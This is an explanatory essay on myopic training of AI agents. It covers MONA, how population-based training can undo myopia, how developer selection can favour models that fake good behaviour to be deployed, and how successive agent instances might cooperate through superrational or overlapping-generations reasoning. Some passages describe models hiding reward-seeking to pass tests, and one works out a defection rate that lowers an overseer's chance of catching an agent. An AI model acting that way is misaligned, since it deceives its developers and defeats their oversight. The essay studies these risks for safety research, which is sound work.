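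Redwood Research suggests using MONA to produce agents that care only about the return on their current action. Developers could then set the approval to zero on real tasks and reward only the final result, so that all the agent's actions would work toward it. But at each step the agent would still care only about the return on that action, which might make it harder for the agent to collude with itself across steps in a takeover. Redwood Research takes little comfort from this because it thinks arguments that collusion is difficult are very fragile.

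### What short training costs

An agent that learns only what its overseer approves of will fail to learn some good strategies as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. It would have been difficult or impossible for a program trained with MONA to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks a top player might have approved of the move, since commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

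An agent trained with MONA should be able to surpass an amateur overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect from the next step, MONA produces an agent at least as good as the expert. Lindner adds that judging is often easier than inventing. He regularly sees research proposals that he recognizes as excellent but would not have come up with himself.

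Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For example, developers might evaluate an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day. In Camera Dropbox, agents that optimized over more steps usually performed better but were more likely to block the camera. When the grid was changed so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely optimize over more steps. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

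Approval also costs money, so developers would probably train a model to supply it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or the hack. His best agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of his configurations only once. As he acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

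Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and fix most of their mistakes. Competition could make MONA hard to adopt later. A company that rewarded its shop managers for the year's recorded profit would report better figures than a rival using MONA, even if some of that profit came from tricks. Some valuable work may also be hard to split into steps that people can judge separately. A price rise is fairly easy to evaluate on the day, but the first month of a five-year research project may not be. Developers will therefore be most tempted to use long episodes for work where MONA is hardest to apply.

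### Does training on long tasks change what models value?

Carlsmith argues that longer training makes beyond-episode goals more likely, but he offers no experiments to support this. The MONA studies do not test it either. They measured whether agents used a trick and how well they did their task, but never offered the agents anything that would arrive after the episode ended. Evidence that models can work on longer tasks would not settle the question.

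More realistic experiments may now be possible. Lindner told Filan that his team had wanted to test MONA in more complex settings, but the agents available then were too weak to learn much there. He expected such tests to be considerably easier by 2025.

To find out whether long tasks change a model's goals, researchers would have to separate its goals from its ability to plan. They could train one copy of a model to manage a shop for monthly profit and another for yearly profit. They could offer both copies an investment that loses money this year and pays off in five years, and tell them exactly what it will earn so neither has to predict the return. An agent that cared only about its own episode would refuse. If the copy trained on yearly profit accepted more often, its longer episodes would appear to have given it a goal that extends beyond them. Like Carlsmith's test with the coins and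 the lever, this test would work best on models that do not yet understand they are in training.

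## Can selection among trained models undo myopia?

Suppose the repair company runs fifty copies of its agent, each looking after different software. Every night it trains each copy on that day's score alone, which favors sloppy patches. At the end of the month it ranks the copies by total score and replaces the ten worst with duplicates of the ten best. A copy that always leaves sloppy patches gains 1 point a day and loses 10 to the damage from the day before, so it ends the month far behind a copy that patches cleanly. The monthly total includes nearly all of the damage from sloppy patches, whereas the nightly training doesn't penalize a patch for damage it causes the next day.

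The ranking is an outer loop. Under the strict definition, it makes the episode a month long, because a patch left on the 3rd can affect which copies survive on the 30th. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed experiments to test whether such a loop can undo myopic training. They were mainly concerned with systems that improve their results by changing their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving readers away makes only later predictions easier, so a learner that counts only immediate results has no reason to do it.

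In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner would not learn that behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Myopic training hides incentives but does not remove them, so a change to the training method might reveal them. Krueger and colleagues looked for such changes using "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive it can detect.

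### A game against one's past self

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent's own previous move replaces the other player's move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
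| Cooperated on the last step | +1/2 | 0 |

Each defection adds 1/2 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. The choice has the same structure as the sloppy patch, but the gains and losses are smaller.

The agent cannot see its last move, and its policy is a single number that sets how likely it is to defect. An inner learner adjusts this number using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with γ = 0. The learner should learn to defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Without an outer loop, the learners passed almost every time.

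Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the parameters and settings (such as the learning rate) of the bottom 20 percent with those of the top 20 percent, and then makes small random changes to every learner's settings. In this test, the researchers ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. Large populations with short intervals often failed the test, even though each learner still had a discount factor of zero and the rewards in the table stayed the same.

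A second test produced the same pattern in supervised learning, where a system learns to predict correct answers. The system had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess was zero for each. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the variance of the first number from the next step's error, so it reduces total error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25. The system learned to guess zero under ordinary training, but with population-based training it often learned to guess above 0.5 for the second number.

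### Why short intervals and large populations matter

The inner learner and the outer loop have opposite effects, so the result depends on how often each one acts. Suppose that in the repair company, each night's training multiplies the odds of a clean patch by 0.9, and each round of copying doubles them. If the company copies its best agents every six nights, the odds change by a factor of 0.9⁶ × 2, or about 1.06, per cycle, and clean patches slowly spread. If it copies every seven nights, the factor is about 0.96 and they slowly disappear. With monthly copying, the factor is below 0.09, so copying is far too infrequent to preserve clean patches.

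Large populations help because they are more likely to include a few learners that happen to be very cooperative, while a population of ten may never contain one. In a population of 1,000, a single cooperator could at most double its numbers each round until its copies filled the top fifth, and then gain 200 places a round. If it always ranked highest and its copies kept cooperating, they would take over the population in twelve rounds.

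The outer loop favors cooperation even when it uses the reward from only one step, because each learner's previous move came from nearly the same policy as its present one. A learner that defects with a constant probability p earns −p/2 per step on average. The learners that cooperate most therefore tend to have the highest scores on the last step, even though each would have scored 1/2 more by defecting on that step.

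This works even if the loop copies learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate it with five agents that always cooperate until one of them suddenly switches to defecting. Following the reward table from there, with no inner learning, gives this sequence:

| Step | Rewards of agents 1 to 5 | Copying | Defectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 | 2 |
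| 2 | −1/2, +1/2, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1/2, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, −1/2, 0, 0, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 | 0 |

The defector does well for one step because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation, and its copy does well for one step after taking another agent's place. Both defectors then suffer from their own past defections, and the cooperators replace them.

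Population-based training could thus reveal the incentive in two ways, by counting reward over a longer period or by exploiting the correlation between an agent's policy and its previous move. To separate these effects, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a second REINFORCE algorithm to maximize the learners' total reward over the last T steps. This loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

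The rewards would suggest this. If a learner switches from always cooperating to always defecting within a window of T steps, it gains 1/2 on each step and loses 1 on every step but the first, so its total reward changes by 1 − T/2. Switching gains 1/2 over one step, makes no difference over two, and loses 4 over ten. This outer loop needs a longer time horizon than the inner learner to favor cooperation, whereas population-based training does not.

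### Cooperation without an outer loop

The correlation alone can be enough. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward the agent has received immediately after that action. The agent acted at random 10 percent of the time, so it kept trying both options. This set-up does not reward an action for its later effects, but in three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

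To see how this happens, suppose the agent has spent half its time with cooperation as its preferred action and half with defection. Since half of its random choices match its preference anyway, it follows the preference 95 percent of the time. Its average rewards are then:

| Preferred action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | +0.45 |
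| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods pooled | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating, both when it is usually cooperating and when it is usually defecting. But the agent sees only averages pooled across the two periods, and it cooperates because cooperating has the higher pooled average. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because nearly all of the agent's cooperation took place while it was usually cooperating, when its previous move had set up a good reward, and most of its defections followed other defections.

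The agent sometimes switches back to defecting. The longer it prefers cooperation, the larger the share of its random defections that follow cooperation, so the average for defection rises toward +0.45 until the agent begins to prefer defecting. Those defections then lower the average again. The averages for cooperation and defection balance when the agent has preferred cooperation for about 94 percent of its history, and it then cooperates on about 89 percent of steps. This rough calculation ignores the steps just after each switch, but it comes close to what the experiments found.

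The averages also balance when the agent has preferred cooperation for about 6 percent of its history, but that balance is unstable. Below that share, the agent rates defection as the better choice and drifts toward defecting permanently. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the agent starts. Krueger and colleagues gave their agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its first step as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, though the cooperation lasted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

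In the cooperative runs, the agent's value estimates for cooperation and defection both stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, they were about −0.92 for cooperation and −0.45 for defection, almost exactly the table's figures for a steady defector. The result is fragile, but it shows that setting a discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behavior. This agent only keeps two averages, but one with a model of its situation could also reason deliberately from the link between its choices.

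No learner acquires a long-term goal in these tests. An agent whose entire policy is one probability cannot represent one, and the supervised system only learns to output a slightly wrong number. The outer loop selects behavior that did well over the interval, and a fixed habit of cooperating is enough to do that. A larger model could do as well by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing those with the best long-run results. If conditions changed often, selection might favor planning over habits, because a planner can adjust before it suffers losses. But planning takes computation, and a planner with a poor model of the world may do worse than a simple rule.

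### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. With swapping, a learner that cooperates gives up a reward of 1/2, and the next learner in that environment gains 1. Population-based training ranks the learners against each other, so cooperating hurts a learner's ranking both by lowering its own reward and by raising a rival's.

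The same thing would happen at the repair company if it sent each agent to a different customer every morning. A clean patch would save 10 points for the next agent sent to that customer, while the agent that made it would have to work with whatever patch another agent had left at its new customer. The monthly ranking would then favor sloppy patches, as the nightly training does.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, except with small populations and short intervals between copying. With ten learners and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With context swapping, Q-learning also did not settle into cooperation in any run, because an agent's reward no longer depended on its own previous move.

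The method needs similar environments that do not affect one another. To test it in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click and put an article at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw were more likely to return. The network could therefore make its predictions more accurate by changing readers' interests or by losing readers whose clicks it could not predict.

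One experiment compared 20 ordinarily trained networks with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The copying improved accuracy faster, but it also made the readers' interests change more and faster, and sped up changes in the mix of readers. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up the whole audience.

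The networks under population-based training changed their readers more than equally accurate networks without copying did, but only above 60 percent accuracy. When accuracy was low, they changed their readers less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit such an incentive.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Each site's audience had developed differently, so a network that suited one site could be wrong for the next. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. The simulation is very crude, as its designers acknowledge, and they built it so that recommendations would always change readers somewhat. Their results also depended on starting with a nearly even mix of readers and on the audience changing faster than any reader's interests. But swapping failed in the simulation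 because the audiences differed, and real customers also differ from each other.

### Could the test be run on a language model?

The unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, whereas a finished language model has already been through most of its training. The model would need an objective to play the game, which a researcher could supply by explaining the rewards in a prompt and instructing it to consider only the present step. But its choice might depend on the wording, and if it cooperated, it might just be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text.

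Fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0 would come closer to the original test. If the model kept cooperating while every update favored defection, imitation would be a less convincing explanation, and its developers would have good reason to worry. Defection would be less informative, because the 2020 paper is probably in the training data of many language models, and a model with a long-term goal might recognize the game and defect to appear myopic. Researchers could disguise the game to make it harder to recognize, or write it in an invented language to make imitation harder.

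In late 2022, Murphy and Megan used a different test to look for what they call steering in language models, in which a model chooses its next word to avoid trouble later in the same answer. They asked models to pick at random between an option A and an option B, one full of profanity and conspiracy theories and the other a friendly offer of help, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two letters. They reasoned that a model that considered only the next word should have no preference, because the letters themselves are harmless.

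Across 1,088 such prompts, three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, clearly favored the letter of the friendly option. The untuned GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, as did the tuned models when both options were friendly or both were offensive. But Murphy and Megan later realized that a myopic model could behave the same way, since it might avoid a letter just because it was next to offensive text in the prompt, without anticipating what it would have to write afterwards.

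They therefore planned a second experiment, in which some prompts would lead the model to repeat the whole option and others to give only its letter. If the model avoided the offensive option more strongly when it expected to repeat it, it would appear to be looking ahead, but only within a single episode when training rates answers as a whole. Murphy and Megan suggest a test across several episodes as future work, and say they would be really surprised by a positive result from models like GPT-3.

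*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a possible positive result, in which a language model makes a worse prediction on one example so that later examples become easier to predict, much as the learners with an outer loop spoiled their second guess. The paper suggests this could happen if a model adopted a decision theory that favors cooperation with its future copies, but its experiments do not test this.

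### Are developers an outer loop?

Developers usually try different learning rates, abandon runs that go badly, compare the finished models and base the next one on whatever worked best. This process resembles population-based training, with people doing the ranking, and it could in principle favor models that give up reward in one episode for more in another.

Whether selection undoes myopia depends first on what the developers compare. A benchmark that starts every task with a fresh copy of the software misses the damage a sloppy patch does the next day, so it would rank the sloppy agent first. Comparing models on such isolated tasks repeats the bias of short training rather than correcting it. Developers would favor the clean patcher only if they compared agents after a longer period of work on the same software, or asked customers how well the software was working a month later.

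Most tuning is also weaker than the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues used. That method copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, many times in one run. They point out that this gives it more control than most outer loops. A developer who picks a better learning rate and then trains a new model from scratch passes on only the learning rate. If an earlier model had learned a goal that extended to other episodes, the new model would have to learn it again.

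An essay from Redwood Research describes a more direct way that developers' choices can favor longer goals. Developers usually reject a model that visibly misbehaves, which gives an advantage to models that want deployment for its own sake. The essay calls these models deployment influence-seekers. They will give up reward on the current episode if doing so improves their chances of being deployed.

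Suppose a model fails an honest test by accepting control of its training and setting its reward to the maximum. Its developers then discard it and train another, or train the same one to refuse the offer. Either way, they may end up with a model whose goal is to be selected, and which therefore behaves well whenever bad behavior could get it rejected. The change from seeking reward to seeking selection could be small. A model that has always survived by getting high reward may treat a test where high reward leads to its removal as an exception, and protect its position instead.

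Such a model cares about more than the current episode, but not necessarily about the distant future. Redwood Research expects influence-seekers generally to care about the period over which someone is selecting among them, such as the time until someone next chooses a model or until a deployment ends. Caring about influence decades from now would be more typical of a schemer. Selection by developers could therefore extend a goal's time limit from one task to several months without removing the limit.

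Reinforcement learning might also produce influence-seekers directly. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20 percent. Beyond this limit, a higher return no longer leads to more reinforcement. An agent that took large risks for a very high return would then lose out to one that cared directly about how much training reinforced it. Redwood Research considers it equally plausible that the agent would keep wanting reward but lose interest in very large amounts of it.

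### What rejection does to the mix of models

Rejecting bad models favors good ones as well as deceptive ones. Suppose that 60 percent of a developer's training runs produce a model that openly chases reward, 30 percent produce the model it intended, and 10 percent produce a hidden influence-seeker. A test catches the open reward-seeker 80 percent of the time and never catches the other two. If the developer retrains from scratch until a model passes, the chances are:

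| Tests the model has passed | Open reward-seeker | Intended model | Hidden influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Two, with independent errors | 6% | 71% | 24% |

Testing more than doubles the chance of getting the intended model, so the developer is right to test, but it also raises the chance of getting a hidden influence-seeker by the same factor. Because the tests cannot distinguish between the two, the ratio stays at three intended models for every influence-seeker. If the starting figures had been 3 percent for intended models and 10 percent for influence-seekers, most of the models that passed both tests would be influence-seekers.

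Training against the test can be worse than discarding the models that fail it. Discarding a model doesn't change the next run, but training changes the model that failed, and the easiest way for it to pass may be to hide its reward-seeking. Some open reward-seekers would then become hidden ones, and the favorable three-to-one ratio would shrink.

### Can a few selections outweigh thousands of updates?

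Developers make few such choices compared with the number of training updates. Choosing the best of ten models can raise the chance of getting a rare trait at most about tenfold. If 1 percent of runs produce a model with the trait, and the developer always picks such a model when one appears, the chance of ending up with one rises to 9.6 percent.

Training updates that work against far-sighted behavior can easily cancel the effect of selection. If every update lowered the odds of far-sighted behavior by a tenth of a percent, ten thousand updates would lower them by a factor of about 22,000. To offset that, the developer would need five perfect rounds of choosing the best of ten models, with each round starting from the previous winner's parameters. In the unit tests, the inner learner pushed steadily toward defection, and population-based training could overcome it only by copying large numbers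 of learners at short intervals. A developer that compares a handful of models every few months applies much weaker selection.

The comparison changes if the updates do not work against the trait. A model with the goal of being deployed will try to do well in training, since low reward would make deployment less likely. If this goal leads to the same actions as pursuing reward for its own sake, even ten thousand updates would not change the odds that the model has it. A single decision about which model to release could then affect those odds more than all the training before it.

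Training may not be quite so neutral, because a model that can pursue selection only by earning reward may lose the habit of looking for other ways. A schemer might lose the habit of checking whether reward still serves its goal for the same reason. Redwood Research notes, however, that evaluations put separate pressure on models to pass them, and that this pressure also favors schemers. Developers therefore can't infer much from the number of selection steps until they know how training treats the goal. A habit of giving up reward in the current episode for the sake of later ones will probably not survive long training with only occasional selection to support it, but a model's wish to be deployed could easily survive if it doesn't reduce its reward.

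Developers could limit this selection by keeping some tests out of training and accepting the results. Redwood Research thinks competition makes that difficult, because a company whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models can either deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Keeping the tests out of training also isn't enough. A developer that tries twenty changes to its training method and keeps the one with the best test results has selected for passing the tests, even if no model was trained on them. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to find out why a change improved the results before relying on it.

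## Can successive instances cooperate when each cares only about its own episode?

An agent may also start to protect later episodes because it concludes that doing so helps it in its own episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this possibility with the example of a button. Pressing the button gives an agent 1 point in its own episode but makes the agent in the next episode lose 10, as with the sloppy patch. Each agent wants only the reward in its own episode.

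Pressing earns an agent 1 more point than not pressing, whatever the previous agent did. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gains 1 point and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9. If none of them pressed, each would get 0, which is better for every agent except the first.

Xu and Hubinger imagine the agents making a deal in which each refrains if and only if its predecessor did. The agents cannot negotiate this deal, because each one's episode ends before the next begins. But successive instances of a model run the same program on much the same problem, so each agent can expect its predecessor to have made the same decision it is about to make. This reasoning is called superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason the same way will make the same choice.

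### How strong does the link have to be?

Let p₁ be the probability that the predecessor pressed if the current agent presses, and p₀ the probability that it pressed if the current agent refrains. The agent then expects:

press: 1 − 10p₁

refrain: −10p₀

Refraining is better if p₁ − p₀ is more than 0.1. Suppose the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that its predecessor pressed if it presses too, and a 40 percent chance if it refrains. Pressing is then worth −5 and refraining −4, so it refrains. If the estimates were 55 and 50 percent, pressing would be worth −4.5 and refraining −5, so it would press.

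If the predecessor reached the same decision through the same reasoning with probability q, and its decision was otherwise unrelated to this one, then p₁ − p₀ equals q. The threshold then means that the agent should refrain if it thinks the chance of a shared decision is more than one in ten. Two instances of one model facing the same button would easily exceed that chance.

Whether the agent should count this kind of link depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an action matter. The predecessor has already acted, so p₁ and p₀ are equal for this purpose and the agent presses the button. Under evidential decision theory, the agent's own choice is evidence about the predecessor's, so the agent should refrain above the threshold. Under functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere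 it runs, including in the predecessor, and this also favors refraining. According to one sentence in the post, agents who accept such reasoning might "press the button", but the argument requires that they not press it.

The evidential argument fails if the agent already knows what its predecessor did. A repair agent that opens the software and finds yesterday's damage learns nothing more about its predecessor's behavior from its own choice, so it leaves a sloppy patch. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing anything, could still patch cleanly.

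Cooperation can also fail if each agent knows its position in the sequence. The first agent gains nothing by refraining, so it presses. The second can work out that the first pressed regardless, so it has no reason to refrain either. The same reasoning then applies to the third agent and each one after it. Xu and Hubinger's agents avoid this because each thinks it probably has a predecessor but need not know how many came before it.

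### When an agent does not know which episode it is in

An agent that is uncertain which time step it is in can have reason to refrain from pressing, even if its choice isn't linked to any other agent's. In a variation on the button example, pressing still gives the agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after time step 1,000. If the agent assigns probability q to being past that step itself, its expected gain from pressing is 1 − 10q points, so it should refrain if q is more than 0.1.

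The threshold is the same as before, but here pressing would cause the loss, so a causal decision theorist also refrains above it. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at any step of a run. In a run of 1,100 steps, it has about a 9 percent chance of being past step 1,000, so it presses. In a run of 1,200 steps, the chance is about 17 percent, so it refrains. With a reliable clock, it would press at step 500 and refrain at step 1,500, acting only in its own interest both times.

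Xu and Hubinger worry that an agent might be similarly unsure whether it is in training or deployment. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post that proposes a way to prevent deception, describes such a game. In its simplest version, an agent faces one training situation and then one deployment situation, but it can't tell them apart and remembers nothing. If it defects in training, it gets 1 point and an overseer stops it. It gets 4 points if it defects in deployment and nothing if it never defects.

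An agent that defects with probability d in each situation expects d + 4d(1 − d) points. This is highest at d = 5/8, at about 1.56 points, compared with 1 for an agent that always defects. The post gives one third instead, which is the answer to a standard puzzle with different payoffs. If ten deployment situations followed the training situation, the best probability would fall to about 24 percent, for an expected 3.1 points. The more chances the agent expects to have in deployment, the less often it should defect in each situation, and the harder it becomes for the overseer to catch.

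Xu and Hubinger also give an example with two agents at once. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect in a game like the prisoner's dilemma. Their actions then have a 50 percent chance of being swapped, in which case each receives the reward for what the other tried to do.

| Choices | Alice's reward without swapping | Alice's average reward with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
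| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

Without swapping, Alice gains by defecting if Bob cooperates, but if Bob defects she gets −1 either way. Defection is therefore only weakly dominant: it is never worse and sometimes better, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it is always better. If the chance of swapping is above one third, Alice does better by cooperating whatever Bob does.

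The lesson does not depend on the dominance being weak. If a lone cooperator received −2 instead of −1, the game would be a true prisoner's dilemma, but with a 50 percent chance of swapping, cooperating would still earn Alice 1 point more on average than defecting, whatever Bob chose. Xu and Hubinger compare her position to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Selfish people behind the veil would choose fairly generous rules, and would presumably want to change some of them once they knew their place.

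### Paying for the chance to exist

In a counterfactual mugging, an agent gives something up because a predictor would have rewarded its willingness to do so in a situation that did not occur. Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the current agent and gives 10 points to the agent in the previous episode.

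An agent facing these buttons could simply press STOP. But its predecessor may be simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and would prefer a successor that defers. Since the agent might be inside that simulation, it may press DEFERENCE to improve its chance of existing. Xu and Hubinger add that the predecessor might not need a simulation, since it could perhaps predict what its successor will do by reasoning alone.

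For this to work, an agent that wants only reward needs some further benefit from existing. With the two buttons alone, it would get −1 by existing and deferring, which is worse than the 0 it would presumably get by never existing. Suppose it also earns 5 points during its episode before it reaches the buttons. If it is created, it then ends up with 4 points by deferring or 6 by pressing STOP. Suppose also that the predecessor creates only agents it expects to defer, and predicts correctly with probability a. A policy of deferring then has an expected reward of 4a, and a policy of stopping has an expected reward of 6(1 − a), so deferring is better if a is above 0.6.

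A causal decision theorist that was sure it was real would still press STOP, because it already exists and stopping is worth 2 points more from then on. An updateless agent would defer. Xu and Hubinger are concerned that a deployed model could reason like the updateless agent. Even if its own goal covered only the present, it might suspect that it exists only because it defers to the values of earlier versions, and so go along with those values at least partly if it gave up little by doing so.

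### Why ordinary repayment needs overlapping episodes

People often cooperate because someone they help today can help them tomorrow. Successive instances can't reciprocate this way if their episodes are separate. Tuesday's repair agent may benefit from Monday's clean patch, but it can't raise Monday's score, which is already final.

If the company sets Monday's score on Wednesday, Tuesday's agent could repay a clean patch with a good review. But by the strict definition, Monday's episode then lasts until Wednesday, so delaying the score is one way to make the two agents' episodes overlap.

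Economists have studied this arrangement in organizations whose members come and go. Cremer (1986) argued in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that members with finite careers can cooperate more in an organization with no end date than they would in a single encounter. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle analyzed a version in which members decide each period whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone present.

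Suppose each repair agent's episode lasts three days, and one agent starts every morning as another finishes, so three are always at work. Each day, any of them can put 1.5 points' worth of effort into maintaining their shared tools, which gives each of the three 1 point. No agent would do this for its direct benefit, since it would lose half a point. Now suppose the agents follow a rule that each does maintenance on its first two days and skips it on its third, and if anyone breaks the rule, all maintenance stops for good.

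| Agent's day | Points from now on if it keeps the rule | Points from now on if it stops contributing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Third | 2 | Not applicable, as the rule lets it rest |

An agent that works gets 2 points from the day's maintenance and loses 1.5 by working. If it stops, it still gets 1 point that day from the other agent's work, but nothing afterwards. So it works every day except its last, when nobody can punish it later and no rule could give it a reason to work. The practice can continue for years even though no agent cares about anything beyond its own three days.

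Because agents are exempt from work on their last day, each gets 3 points over its life, compared with 4.5 if all of them worked every day. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that such losses become negligible if agents live and overlap for long enough, so that they can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome. But cooperation is not guaranteed in these models. If none of the repair agents expects the others to do maintenance, each does best by doing none.

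Under Dickson and Shepsle's conditions, the repair agents' rule would survive even if a day's work reduced an agent's score by up to 2.5 points. At 2.5 points, an agent takes a net loss of half a point on each of its first two days in return for 2 points on its third. This resembles a career in which junior staff do the hard work and senior staff enjoy the benefits. Cremer found that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be the best arrangement.

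### Can agents be induced to help their successors?

Shared tools benefit the agents who are present, but the button harms an agent that comes later. *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) models this harder case. Each generation can pay for something that helps only later generations, such as a cleaner environment, and for something that helps only the old, such as a pension. Selfish people will spend nothing on later generations if that is the only decision they make, but they may pay for both if their own pensions depend on doing so.

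The repair agents could do the same. Suppose that on its second day, each agent can make a clean patch, which loses it 1 point and helps only agents that have not yet started. It can also give up 2 points to help the oldest agent finish its work, which earns that agent 5 points. If it does both, the next agent will help it on its last day, so it gives up 3 points and gets 5. If it skips either one, it gets no help.

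This calculation does not include the clean patch's benefit to later agents, so the bargain would be equally stable if the patch saved them 10 points, 1,000 points or nothing. Rangel likewise finds that whether selfish generations will invest in future generations does not depend on the return or how long it takes to arrive. This kind of cooperation can therefore preserve pointless sacrifices as easily as useful ones.

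Cooperation also depends on the next agent being able to withhold its help. If the company guaranteed every agent help worth 5 points on its last day, no agent would have a reason to make clean patches. Rangel similarly argues that compulsory support for the old can crowd out voluntary investment in the young.

### What the agents have to know about the past

An agent can reward good conduct only if it can find out what others did, and one day's record may not be enough. Suppose it sees that yesterday's agent refused to help the oldest one. That refusal could have violated the rule or properly punished an earlier violation. To tell which, today's agent has to know what happened the day before yesterday, and perhaps earlier.

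Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, showed that cooperation can break down when agents see only a limited part of the past. Suppose each agent can see the last five days. Its successor will not see the earliest of those days, so the successor's treatment of the agent cannot depend on how the agent responded to what happened then. The agent therefore has no reason to respond to that day, and a five-day memory works like a four-day memory. The same argument reduces four days to three, and so on until no agent responds to the past.

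This conclusion can fail if agents choose at random between options that are equally good for them. But Bhaskar found that solutions that rely on this are not robust to small random differences in what the agents want. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if newcomers see only recent history. Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, studied newcomers who know the past only from what their predecessors tell them. Their predecessors' accounts might replace a record, but a departing agent may have no reason to tell the truth.

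Records weaken superrational cooperation, at least among evidential agents, because an agent that knows what its predecessor did can no longer treat its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor did. If a company erased all notes and traces every night, its agents could not reward each other's past conduct, but each agent would also be uncertain about what its predecessor did, which is when the superrational argument works best.

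Even perfect records do not help if everyone knows which day is the last. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, explains that repeating a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times does not make cooperation rational, a result related to the chainstore paradox. Suppose all three repair agents know that the company will shut them down on Friday. Nobody does maintenance on Friday, because there is no later day on which the others could respond. Nobody does it on Thursday either, because there is no future maintenance to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

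Overlapping episodes normally keep cooperation from collapsing, because whenever one agent reaches its last day, others still have days ahead of them. A developer that wanted to prevent cooperation could therefore end all the episodes at once and announce the date in advance. This would not stop superrational agents from cooperating, because their cooperation does not depend on later rewards or punishments.

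### Could an agent be built to refuse these deals?

Xu and Hubinger consider giving agents what they call a dumb decision theory. Such an agent would always defect against copies of itself and try to cheat on any bargain with agents it can't meet. It would never reason about uncertainty over who or where it is, or pay in a counterfactual mugging. It would also never turn itself into, or build, an agent that does these things.

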